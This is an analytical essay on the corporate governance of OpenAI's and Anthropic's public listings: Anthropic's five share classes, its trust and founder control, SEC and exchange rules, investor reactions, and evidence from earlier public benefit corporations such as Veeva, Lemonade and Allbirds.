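Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's boards, also runs Sierra. Suppose Sierra has revenue of $200 million and pays OpenAI $10 million a year, while OpenAI has revenue of $30 billion. Taylor would not be independent under the New York Stock Exchange's limit on such payments, which would be $4 million, but he could be under Nasdaq's, which would be $1.5 billion.

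OpenAI Group has nine known directors, and Altman cannot count as independent. If Taylor and the two bank chief executives, whose banks are OpenAI customers, also failed the independence test, five of the nine would remain, just enough for a majority. OpenAI could meet the ordinary rules if it chose its exchange and directors carefully, so investors might reasonably question a decision to claim the exemption.

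The overlap between the two boards, which worries the company's critics most, would hardly matter to an exchange. SEC rules normally keep people affiliated with a controlling entity off the audit committee, but they make an exception for someone whose only connection is a seat on both boards and who receives only ordinary directors' fees. The exchanges also accept unequal voting rights that exist when a company lists. They restrict later reductions in public stockholders' voting rights, so OpenAI is better off having created Class N before the listing.

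### The EyesOnOpenAI letter

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wrote to the SEC in the summer of 2026. Two of its members, Aguilar and Bracy, explained its case in Fortune on 22 July. They argue that the SEC has a duty to "pause or condition" the offering until OpenAI has fully disclosed its governance risks and what they could cost investors. They name these risks:

- the Foundation has almost complete control over the board through a little-known class of stock;
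- it has sole authority over safety and security decisions, which the certificate does not define;
- it can sell its 26% stake and keep control;
- California's decision not to object was conditional, and the state is investigating OpenAI;
- a court or regulator might find the nonprofit's stake too small and order OpenAI Group to increase it;
- OpenAI's leaders have conflicts of interest that it has not disclosed.

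They add that OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public.

The second point is overstated, because the safety clause leaves decisions with OpenAI Group's directors and the committee's right is in addition to theirs. Any competent prospectus would include the first and third points. The letter is more useful on California and fair value, which OpenAI has an incentive to discuss only briefly. The state's lawsuit in November made the coalition's warning about California seem more credible.

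The SEC already holds up an offering until the disclosure is complete. If the coalition uses "condition" to mean more disclosure, it is asking for a thorough version of this normal review. If the coalition means changes to Class N or the boards, the SEC has no general power to require them.

Neither the SEC nor OpenAI appears to have replied publicly to the letter by early December. The SEC keeps its comments on a draft confidential and publishes the correspondence no earlier than 20 business days after the registration statement takes effect. Even if the staff asked about every point in the letter, the public could learn this only after investors had bought shares in the offering. The SEC's correspondence with Anthropic should come out first, and may show how closely the staff question a company whose stockholders can't choose most of the directors.

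### The SEC's plans to lighten disclosure

The coalition made its request while the SEC was moving toward simpler rules for listed companies, which its chair, Paul Atkins, has promoted in speeches such as *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets Through Regulatory Simplification*. Aguilar and Bracy write that the agency has embraced the slogan "Make IPOs Great Again" and has proposed rules that would require less disclosure from higher-valued companies going public. They argue that a lower standard would be dangerous for a company that could be worth $1 trillion.

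Current law already allows lighter disclosure for a newly public company with annual revenue below $1.235 billion, on the grounds that full compliance costs a small company too much. OpenAI's revenue is far above that limit, and the cost argument is weak for a company that can raise $122 billion in one round. Lighter rules could let OpenAI provide fewer years of accounts or less detail about pay, but would be unlikely to let it omit Class N or the safety clause, because a prospectus must still include whatever it needs to avoid misleading investors. A proposal has no effect until the SEC adopts it, and OpenAI might list before then.

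Like the coalition, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, has pressed the SEC for scrutiny. It wrote about SpaceX, in which it owned no stock, but also urged thorough reviews in general as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to list, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

### What investors and analysts have said about the structure

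In a 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that "many potential investors" had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's structure. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* says this directly contradicts a Bloomberg report that one of those rounds was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since a round can attract more money than the company seeks even if some investors stay away. But OpenAI was defending its restructuring at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize the refusals.

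SoftBank was less troubled. After OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, SoftBank's finance chief told analysts that from its perspective "nothing has really changed". SoftBank had cared mostly about the caps on profits, which OpenAI removed. Two months after the recapitalization, SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment (Ebrahim, 2026). A private investor of that size can also negotiate its own terms and get answers from management, which someone buying 100 shares on an exchange cannot do.

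On 12 May 2026 Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine others asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings carefully. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports their argument that state pensions would probably be "forced buyers". A fund that tracks an index has to buy the companies in it, regardless of their governance. If OpenAI made up 1% of an index, a pension plan with $10 billion in a fund tracking it would own about $100 million of OpenAI stock, with no realistic way to change the board. In the letter, which focused on Altman, they accused him of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", as Columbia Gorge News quoted it. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Law's request for comment.

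Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that under OpenAI's 2025 plan the nonprofit would act like a corporate foundation serving the business, and the business would escape "the basic shareholder accountability attached to publicly traded firms". If he is right, investors would give up their power over the board and the public would get little in return. Ebrahim, who teaches at Tufts University, argues that the board decides both how to weigh the different interests and what to report about the benefits and harms the company causes, a point that also applies after a listing.

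Market analysts have said little about the structure. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told Axios that the timing of the SEC's review of one company could affect what the other disclosed. Anthropic has since published its filing, but OpenAI has not. OpenAI can therefore see which governance risks Anthropic disclosed, and would have to explain leaving out any similar ones.

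## Anthropic's November 2026 listing

Anthropic differs from OpenAI in who controls it and what the controllers own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, is not a charity and has no economic stake in the company, whereas the OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group when the recapitalization closed. Anthropic's seven co-founders also own a large stake in the company and control a majority of the general stockholder vote. Altman has neither a large stake in OpenAI nor majority control of its stockholder vote. Public investors in Anthropic therefore have to consider two controlling groups that could disagree.

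### The five classes of stock

Anthropic described its share classes on the cover of its registration statement of 26 October 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company set its price, describes them in almost the same words.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, co-founders and other stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
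| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

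The general vote covers most of what stockholders decide, including the board seats that the trust does not fill. Class F keeps its 50.1% of this vote however many new shares Anthropic sells. If 12 billion of the company's roughly 17 billion shares are Class A, the 1.127 billion shares sold in the offering would make up about 6.6% of the company but carry only 4.7% of the general vote. The co-founders' Class A shares, about 1.68 billion, would add another 7%, bringing the founders' total to 57%.

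Class N shares let Anthropic's suppliers invest heavily without gaining influence over the board. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when the supplier sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%.

Suppliers can still influence Anthropic through contracts. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons and missed such a target, it could lose financing as well as sales, and neither the trust nor the founders could prevent that by voting.

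### How the board's seven seats are filled

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. If the founders agree, they decide all three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the trust's and the founders' powers together, because they belong to separate votes. The trust has no share of the general vote, and Class F carries no vote on the trust's four seats.

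A public investor can therefore vote on three directors but can't change the result for any of them. In the example above, a rival candidate backed by every Class A holder except the founders would get 43% of the vote and lose. Making the board larger would not help, because the trust's directors must always be a majority of the authorized seats.

The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report on an early copy of the filing, identifies two of the three generally elected directors as Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair. The third had not been named. The trust had appointed Reed Hastings of Netflix, former Microsoft and General Motors chief financial officer Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

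That vacancy left three trust directors and three others, so the board could split evenly. As loops pointed out, the charter in force in early October let the chief executive break a tie. If the charter adopted for the listing kept that rule, the trust loses its majority on a divided board whenever one of its seats is empty.

### What happens when the founders disagree

The Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, a limited liability company whose members are the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the members decides how to cast all of the share's votes, so four founders can outvote the other three and all public investors combined.

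If the founders have no majority, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 55% of the Class A votes are in favor. The Class F votes would also divide 55 to 45, and the proposal would pass. Each Class A share would in effect count about twice as much as usual. A lasting disagreement among the founders is the most likely way for outside investors to gain real influence in the near future.

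As founders leave, fewer are needed for a majority. A majority is three of five remaining founders, or two of three, so the Amodeis could control the general vote by themselves if only one other founder stayed. Class F disappears once there have been fewer than three founder members for 90 days. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the founders can also choose to end their control ten years after the listing, which would be November 2036.

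Lichtenberg notes that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over Class F. The remaining 2% would be about 4.8 million shares, or 0.03% of the company. Giving stock away may not transfer its ordinary Class A votes, since Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. Those votes would matter if the founders were deadlocked or Class F had ended.

After Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Stockholders could then replace only about a third of the board in a year. Companies used to adopt such "staggered" boards to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have dropped them. Anthropic's would begin just when public investors' votes first carried significant weight, although the trust would still elect most of the directors.

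### Who chooses the trustees

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. There are five seats, and four trustees held office in late October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank;
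- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October.

Under the rules Anthropic has published, neither investors nor the founders vote on new trustees. This protects the trust from people who would profit by weakening it, but a poor group of trustees could keep choosing people like themselves. Anthropic has said that both the company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust's terms. The company is poorly placed to do so, since the trustees elect most of the board that would have to authorize a suit against them.

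loops also found references in the charter to a voting agreement between the trust and other parties, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Such an agreement could restrict whom the trust elects. Under the same charter, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of its shares.

### Who can override the trust

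The trust has less control over one of its four directors than over the other three. According to 凤凰网, this is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or tries to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to Anthropic's employees, who presumably vote through Class E.

This is probably what Mowshowitz means by writing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Suppose all seven directors favor releasing a model and the trustees want to stop the release. The trustees could replace three of their directors with people who oppose it, but they would need a fourth vote to win. If the nominating committee refused to let them remove the designated director and the employees agreed with the committee, the release would go ahead by four votes to three.

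The founders can't start this process alone, because it needs the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, but she may need other members' support. The employees might also side with the trust. Many of them joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and they would probably know more about the model than the trustees.

But employees also have money at stake. Class E has no economic value, yet many of the people who vote it own other stock or options. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, still had options on 11.1 million shares at $1.299 each after a sale in late November, according to Rao's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership*. At $90 a share, the options were worth almost $1 billion, and a 30% fall in the price would have cost him about $300 million. Few employees have that much, but a staff vote gives the decision to people who may have most of their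 wealth in the company, instead of to trustees who have no financial interest in it.

According to 凤凰网, TechCrunch compared the arrangement with the 2023 employee revolt that returned Altman to OpenAI, and said Anthropic had turned this kind of employee power into a formal rule. That may be an improvement, because Anthropic's employees can settle a dispute over one board seat with a vote, while OpenAI's could only threaten to leave, which could have destroyed the company.

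Once the founders' control is over, the trust continues until 85% of ordinary stockholders vote to end it, or until it decides to withdraw with the board's approval. The early October charter also allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes.

If the 85% counts all Class A and Class N shares, anyone with slightly more than 15% could block a vote to end the trust. The founders now own about 10%, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund owns 5%, though the founders will own far less by then if they keep their pledge. Amazon could not block the vote alone because of its 12% cap. Low turnout might be an even bigger obstacle to ending the trust. Many small investors never vote, so a threshold based on all outstanding shares could be impossible to reach even if nearly everyone who voted wanted to end the trust.

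The listing has therefore made the trust safer from investors. When Anthropic was private, a few venture capital firms and technology companies could have formed a large majority, but organizing millions of public stockholders would be much harder.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share, and says in its filing that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions are a weak substitute for the trust, because the balancing duty permits almost any considered decision.

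### The warnings to investors

Anthropic warned that Class A stockholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. It also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", and that these decisions could reduce the value of Class A stock.

The reference to long-term interests is unusual because it told investors that a decision by Anthropic might never benefit them financially. Companies often defend caution by arguing that it will eventually be profitable, and many investors would accept delayed returns on those terms.

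Anthropic also claims controlled-company status under Nasdaq's rules because the trust elects most of its board. It uses the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the nominating committee. That committee can challenge the trust over its designated director, so the exemption gives a founder a part in limiting the trust's power.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The fund has the same claim on Anthropic's profits as any other holder of that many shares, but no vote on the company's directors.

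The OpenAI Foundation holds charitable wealth and also controls the company, while Anthropic divides these roles between the fund, which holds stock, and the trust, which chooses directors. A decision that cost Anthropic $1 billion would cost the fund about $50 million and the trust nothing, so the trustees have no grant budget to protect when they make those choices.

That advantage depends on who decides what the fund gives away, which Zinner treats as one of the main issues after the listing. If the trustees had a large part in those decisions, they would face some of the same pressure as OpenAI's directors. If Anthropic's managers made the decisions, the fund would look more like a corporate foundation and could favor causes that help the company's reputation. Funding an independent laboratory to test Anthropic's models might do more for the company's mission than funding a popular cause,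 but the tests might also produce results that hurt sales.

The fund will presumably have to sell stock to pay for large grants, and the shares it sells would generally become Class A shares. If it sold everything, the number of Class A shares in the earlier example would rise from 12 billion to 12.85 billion. Each other Class A holder's voting power would fall by about 7%, but the founders would still have 50.1% of the vote through Class F.

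### The offering and the first weeks of trading

Demand grew quickly in the last days before the sale. On 17 November Anthropic was planning to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later the offering had grown to 980 million shares at $83, 6% above the top of the range (Anthropic, 2026). The underwriters then used their option to buy another 147 million.

Anthropic (2026) reported these final amounts when the sales closed on 20 November:

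| Sale | Shares | Amount before fees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class A, sold by Anthropic | 1,103,351,354 | $91.6 billion |
| Class A, sold by existing stockholders | 23,648,646 | About $2.0 billion |
| Class N, sold privately | 313,253,007 | $26.0 billion |

The seven buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. They paid the same $83 as the public.

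Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. The next day the shares fell to nearly $83 before closing at $88.91, 7% above the offering price. Rao sold 830,000 shares on 27 November at average prices of about $90 and $92. The modest rise over eight days gives little reason to think investors regretted accepting the structure. But eight days is far too short to test the structure, since Anthropic made no visibly expensive decision for the sake of its mission during that time.

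### Why strong demand doesn't show approval

Investors who wanted a stake in the business had to accept its governance. Suppose a fund manager thinks an Anthropic share would be worth $100 with normal voting rights, but takes off 10% because stockholders have so little power. The manager values the share at $90 and buys it at $83 despite disliking the structure. If the discount were 20%, the manager would value the share at $80 and not buy it. A successful offering shows only that enough buyers thought the price made up for whatever they disliked.

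Investors had other reasons to be enthusiastic. On its website for the offering, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. Growth that fast could outweigh a large governance discount, and nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for with ordinary voting rights.

The private sale is even weaker evidence of approval, because the buyers do business with Anthropic. Zinner found that Google's purchase brought in about $10 billion but halved the further financing Anthropic could request from Google, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Google was therefore partly replacing one way of funding a customer with another. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of stock, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it.

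The price of the private sale suggests that a Class A vote is worth little. The partners paid $83 a share for Class N, which has the same economic rights as Class A but normally no vote. If the vote were worth much, they should have paid less. A low value makes sense because 49.9% of the vote can't defeat 50.1%. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the partners had commercial reasons to invest and their shares generally regain the vote when sold to an outsider.

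### Investors, proxy advisers, index providers and scholars

Analysts had expected the filing to settle the question of founder control. Before it became public, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 but thought the details could lower it to 5.5 or raise it to 8.5. It wanted to know whether the Amodeis would get control through a dual-class structure and whether the trust would keep its status. The seven founders got shared control of the general vote, and the trust kept its majority of the board. PitchBook also considered Anthropic simpler than OpenAI because it is a single company, which is true of its corporate form but less convincing for its voting rules.

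Before the listing, Axios expected investors to care more about Anthropic's public benefit status if it caused another conflict like the dispute with the Pentagon, which was still unresolved in June. After the debut, The Irish Times expected Anthropic to spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed the filing as an experiment in corporate governance.

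No large institutional investor, proxy adviser or index provider appears to have taken a public position on Anthropic's structure by early December, but their general policies suggest what they might say. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents many American pension funds, wants companies with unequal voting rights to return to one vote per share within seven years. Institutional Shareholder Services, a proxy adviser that recommends how funds should vote, has applied the same limit to newly listed companies. Class F does not meet that limit because ten years must pass before the founders can choose to give it up.

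A recommendation to vote against Anthropic's directors would be mostly symbolic. Even if every Class A holder except the founders followed it, the founders would still win the vote, and the trust's four directors would not be on the public ballot. A large protest vote could embarrass the company, and management might respond, but it would not have to.

Index providers have more power, because their decisions can bring in billions of dollars from funds that track an index. In 2017, S&P Dow Jones barred newly listed companies with several share classes from the S&P 500, and it lifted the ban in 2023. FTSE Russell adopted a rule in 2017 that unrestricted holders must have more than 5% of a company's votes. In the earlier example, the buyers in Anthropic's offering would have 4.7% of the general vote, so inclusion could depend on which other holders FTSE Russell counted as unrestricted and how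 it treated the trust's separate vote.

Investors also have influence because Anthropic will probably want more of their money. Mowshowitz estimates from the filing that the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing. The $117 billion it expected to keep from the two sales would bring its funds to around $248 billion, less than a third of those commitments. Revenue will pay for some of the rest, but the directors would know that if a string of costly decisions drove the share price down, the next sale of stock would raise less.

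### Jay Ritter's figures on multi-class listings

Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, that make unequal voting rights look normal and profitable. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, as did 41% of all companies that listed. The average over the previous 45 years was about 10%. Since 1980, technology companies with two classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points.

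These returns do not show that unequal votes make companies perform better. Founders can insist on keeping control when investors are eager to buy, so the most promising companies may be more likely to have two classes of shares. A few huge successes can also raise the average. If nine companies matched the market and a tenth beat it by 190 points, the ten would beat it by an average of 19 points.

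Three years is also a short time in which to judge founder control. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste) found that companies with two classes of stock tend to start out with higher valuations than similar companies with one, but that this premium fades in the years after listing. *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, offers the reason that a founder's special skills may matter less as the business changes, while the temptation to misuse control grows as the founder sells stock.

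Gompers, Ishii and Metrick studied the separation of votes from economic rights more directly in *Extreme Governance* (2010). They found that American companies with two classes of stock were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when insiders had more votes. The results were statistically weaker when they tried to account for the possibility that certain kinds of companies choose this structure. Anthropic's founders have about 10% of the economic value and at least 50.1% of the general vote. If they give away 80% of their stock, they will have 2% of the value and the same control, which would widen the gap that the study associates with lower company value.

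Hardly any of the companies in these studies resemble Anthropic, however. Founders or families controlled them, and they usually had no independent trust with the power to pick most of the board. Ritter's figures are therefore good evidence that investors will buy stock with weak voting rights, but a poor guide to how Anthropic's stock will perform.

### Founder entrenchment or protection for the mission

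Critics who accuse the founders of entrenchment have plenty to point to. The chief executive and the chair are siblings, and they and five longtime colleagues control the general vote. They can keep that control while giving away nearly all their shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2% before the listing. Control also makes it easier for founders to keep their jobs. Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). That is tiny compared with the value of his stock, so pay is unlikely to be the main reason to keep control.

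Anthropic defends the plan in its filing by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". There is some evidence for this. They left OpenAI together in 2020, and The Jerusalem Post notes that they have stayed united since. Their plan also spreads power among seven people, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated it in Elon Musk. And they can't elect a majority of the board, unlike the founders of most founder-controlled technology companies.

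The trouble with this defense is that Class F protects the founders' judgment whether or not it serves the mission. If stockholders worried about AI risk proposed that an outside laboratory audit every major model, four founders could block the proposal just as they could block a demand for faster releases. Reuters cited Meta as a warning. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings.

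The trust also weakens the case for Class F. If trustees without a financial stake already choose most of the directors, the mission has some protection even if the founders don't choose the others. Class F does stop investors from filling three seats with people who want quick profits and might win over the designated director. But a share that expired after a fixed number of years, or passed to the trust, could have done that too. The entrenchment charge therefore seems justified as an objection to how long the founders can keep their power, but less convincing as an objection to their having any at the time of the listing.

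### Whether the trust is a safety body

Anthropic describes the trust as an independent group with "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Mowshowitz thinks it still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The current membership supports his view, since the four trustees are strong on public policy and national security but none is mainly known for AI safety research.

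The trust once had such a researcher, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who was among its first trustees in 2023 and left the following year. The same person joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, so by this measure OpenAI's controlling body has more technical safety expertise than Anthropic's.

The trust's formal powers also differ from those of OpenAI's committee, which can require a halt directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and reported that it can stop company decisions. Popular AI, however, found that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trust stops decisions through the directors it elects, but that would take time,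 and the trustees would first have to learn that something was wrong.

Anthropic could reasonably answer that choosing directors takes good judgment about people more than technical knowledge. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, and the company's many safety researchers can advise it. As the head of a drug company, Narasimhan has also had to decide whether products with uncertain dangers are ready for the public. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI specialist, nor are the trustees who elected them, so it isn't obvious who above Anthropic's managers would notice if they understated a risk.

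Investors who fear that the trust will sacrifice their returns may therefore be worrying too much. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he reads it as a sign that the company will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. The trust could elect directors who see this differently, but so far it has mostly elected experienced executives, whom investors might well have chosen themselves.

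## Earlier listed public benefit corporations and xAI's exit from the form

OpenAI and Anthropic both combine PBC status with a controlling body that has its own mission. Most PBCs that listed before Anthropic had no such body, so they are a better test of what the form does by itself. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) found 19 operating companies, all incorporated in Delaware, that had traded publicly as PBCs by the end of 2023. Nine held ordinary initial public offerings (IPOs), five merged with listed shell companies, two listed their existing shares directly, and three were already public when they converted.

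### Laureate, Vital Farms and Lemonade

Laureate Education, a private-equity-backed operator of for-profit universities, became the first listed PBC in February 2017. It had reincorporated in Delaware to adopt the form, as JD Supra noted when the company filed for the offering. Few companies followed at first. According to ImpactAlpha's *A stock market test for stakeholder capitalism*, many people assumed that public investors would shun companies that did not focus strictly on stockholder value.

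Two offerings in 2020 made that assumption look doubtful. The insurer Lemonade raised $319 million, and its shares closed 139% above the offering price on their first day. Vital Farms, a Texas egg producer that had converted from an ordinary Delaware company to a public benefit corporation in 2017, raised $204 million, and its shares jumped 60%. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Morrison & Foerster Discusses Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, all three companies presented their mission to investors as a key part of the reason to buy the stock. Anthropic, by contrast, warned that its structure might hurt even long-term returns.

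Later events had little visible connection to PBC status. Laureate sold most of its universities outside Mexico and Peru and paid more than $1 billion to stockholders, as an ordinary company could have done. The sales did not necessarily harm students, who could continue under a new owner, but PBC status did not obviously hinder the sales either. Lemonade's shares had fallen below their offering price by 2022. Investors had paid very high prices for young technology companies in 2020 and paid much less two years later, whatever their legal form.

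### Veeva's vote and the proposals that failed

The board of Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, asked stockholders to approve the company's conversion to a public benefit corporation. According to Veeva's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, the directors set up a committee in September 2020 to study conversion and consulted stockholders and customers. The chief executive presented the change to stockholders partly as a way to live up to the company's value of "do the right thing". In January 2021, Veeva (2021) announced that 99% of voting stockholders had supported it.

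The 99% vote for Veeva's conversion reflected support from ordinary investors, although holders of its Class B stock could have approved it alone. Cooley PubCo (2021) gives about 136 million Class A shares with one vote each and 15 million Class B shares with ten, so Class B had 150 million of 286 million votes, or 52%. If every share voted, the 1% who did not support the conversion had only about 2.9 million votes. Even if all of those votes were Class A, about 98% of Class A was in favor. Class B became ordinary stock in October 2023, and Veeva has kept its PBC status without that voting bloc.

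Stockholders at other companies rejected the same idea almost as heavily. Faegre Drinker's *Shareholder Proposals Requesting Conversion to Public Benefit Corporations* (2021) counted 15 companies where stockholders' proposals to become a PBC went to a vote that year, including Alphabet, Facebook, Chevron and Citigroup. Most proposals got between 1% and 3% of the vote, and the highest, at Yelp, got nearly 12%. Twelve of the 15 companies had signed a 2019 statement by the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, that pledged commitment to all stakeholders.

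The boards replied that they could already consider other interests, that converting would be expensive, and that nobody knew how courts or investors would treat a PBC. The expense and uncertainty would have applied to Veeva too. The clearest difference is that Veeva's board recommended conversion and the other 15 boards opposed it. Large investors often follow the board on such votes, so neither result is a good measure of what they think of PBCs.

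### Studies of value and investor response

Dammann compared 17 of the 19 listed PBCs with 340 ordinary companies, 20 for each PBC. The matches were Delaware companies that had traded publicly for the same number of years and had similar total assets. The figures are averages for the year in which each PBC first traded as one:

| Measure | PBCs | Ordinary companies | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
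| Tobin's q (market value of the company relative to its assets) | 3.87 | 3.17 | No |
| Market value of the shares | $4.3 billion | $2.4 billion | No |
| Return on assets | −17% | −12% | No |
| Debt as a share of assets | 12% | 24% | Yes |
| Dividends as a share of assets | About 0% | About 1% | Yes |

Dammann suggests that PBCs may pay smaller dividends because they expect to spend money on their social goals. They may also have been fast-growing companies that would rarely pay dividends under any legal form.

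The valuation result comes from too small a sample to rule out an effect of PBC status on a company's price. If Tobin's q has a standard deviation of about 3 across companies, the standard error of the difference between the averages for 17 companies and 340 is √(9/17 + 9/340), or about 0.75. A gap would then have to reach about 1.5 to be significant at the 5% level. A study this size would probably miss an effect that raised or lowered a company's value by a fifth.

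Self-selection would remain a problem even with more data. Founders choose the form when they expect it to help, or at least not to hurt, and investors who dislike it can buy something else. An egg company whose customers pay extra for well-treated hens gives up little by promising to treat them well, so its share price is almost no guide to how investors would value a company that might have to withhold its most profitable product. Timing also matters, because 10 of the 19 companies first traded as PBCs in 2021, when investors were unusually generous, and Dammann's figures do not cover later years.

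Research on private companies has a similar limit. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) studied 295 Delaware PBCs that received investment between 2013 and 2019. Venture capital funds put more than $2.5 billion into them, and the investors included leading mainstream funds as well as specialists in social causes. The form evidently does not deter venture capital funds from investing. But a sample of companies that raised money can't show how many others failed to, or whether the successful ones accepted a lower price.

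An older study largely avoids self-selection, though it is not about PBCs. It looks at "constituency statutes", which some states have passed to let the directors of ordinary companies consider employees, communities and others. These laws apply to every company in the state, including those that never wanted them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Institutional Investors’ Appetite for Alternatives* (2015) describes a comparison of institutional shareholdings before and after the laws, using companies in other states to allow for general trends. Neither the number of institutions holding the stock nor the share they held fell by an economically significant amount. The result is somewhat reassuring, but these laws only permit directors to consider other interests, while a PBC's directors must balance them, so investors who accepted the statutes might still reasonably worry about PBCs.

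### Lawsuits, activists and Allbirds' exit

No stockholder appears to have won a case forcing a listed PBC to pursue its public benefit, and nobody seems to have published a count of attempts. Listed PBCs have faced other kinds of suits that don't depend on PBC status. Customers sued Vital Farms in 2021 over its advertising about how its hens lived, and investors sued the biotechnology company Zymergen after its shares collapsed the same year. Dammann found that none of the 19 charters made it easier for stockholders to sue over the mission, for example by offering to pay their legal costs.

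Activist investors have had more success, although the best-known case involves a company that never became a PBC. The online marketplace Etsy listed as a certified B Corp and intended to become a PBC. *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Solomon, 2021) recounts how activists targeted Etsy after it missed its earnings goals, and how it gave up both the certification and the plan. PBC status would not have protected Etsy much, because the activists could still have campaigned to replace its directors.

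Three of Dammann's 19 companies had ended their SEC registration by the end of 2023. Companies can do this after a takeover or bankruptcy, so the number does not show how many gave up on their missions. Allbirds is a clearer example of a listed company dropping public benefit corporation status. It sold shoes made from wool and other natural materials, and went public in 2021 at $15 a share. By June 2025, its shares had lost more than 96% of that value, adjusted for a reverse split.

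In 2026 Allbirds decided to sell its shoe business, change its name and buy computer chips for AI work, according to Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) Proxy filing summary*. It expected about $35 million from the sale. The plan included a charter amendment to remove its PBC status. Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) attributes this change to the sale. A public benefit written for a shoe company would have made little sense for a business that rents out processors, but the company could have written a new one.

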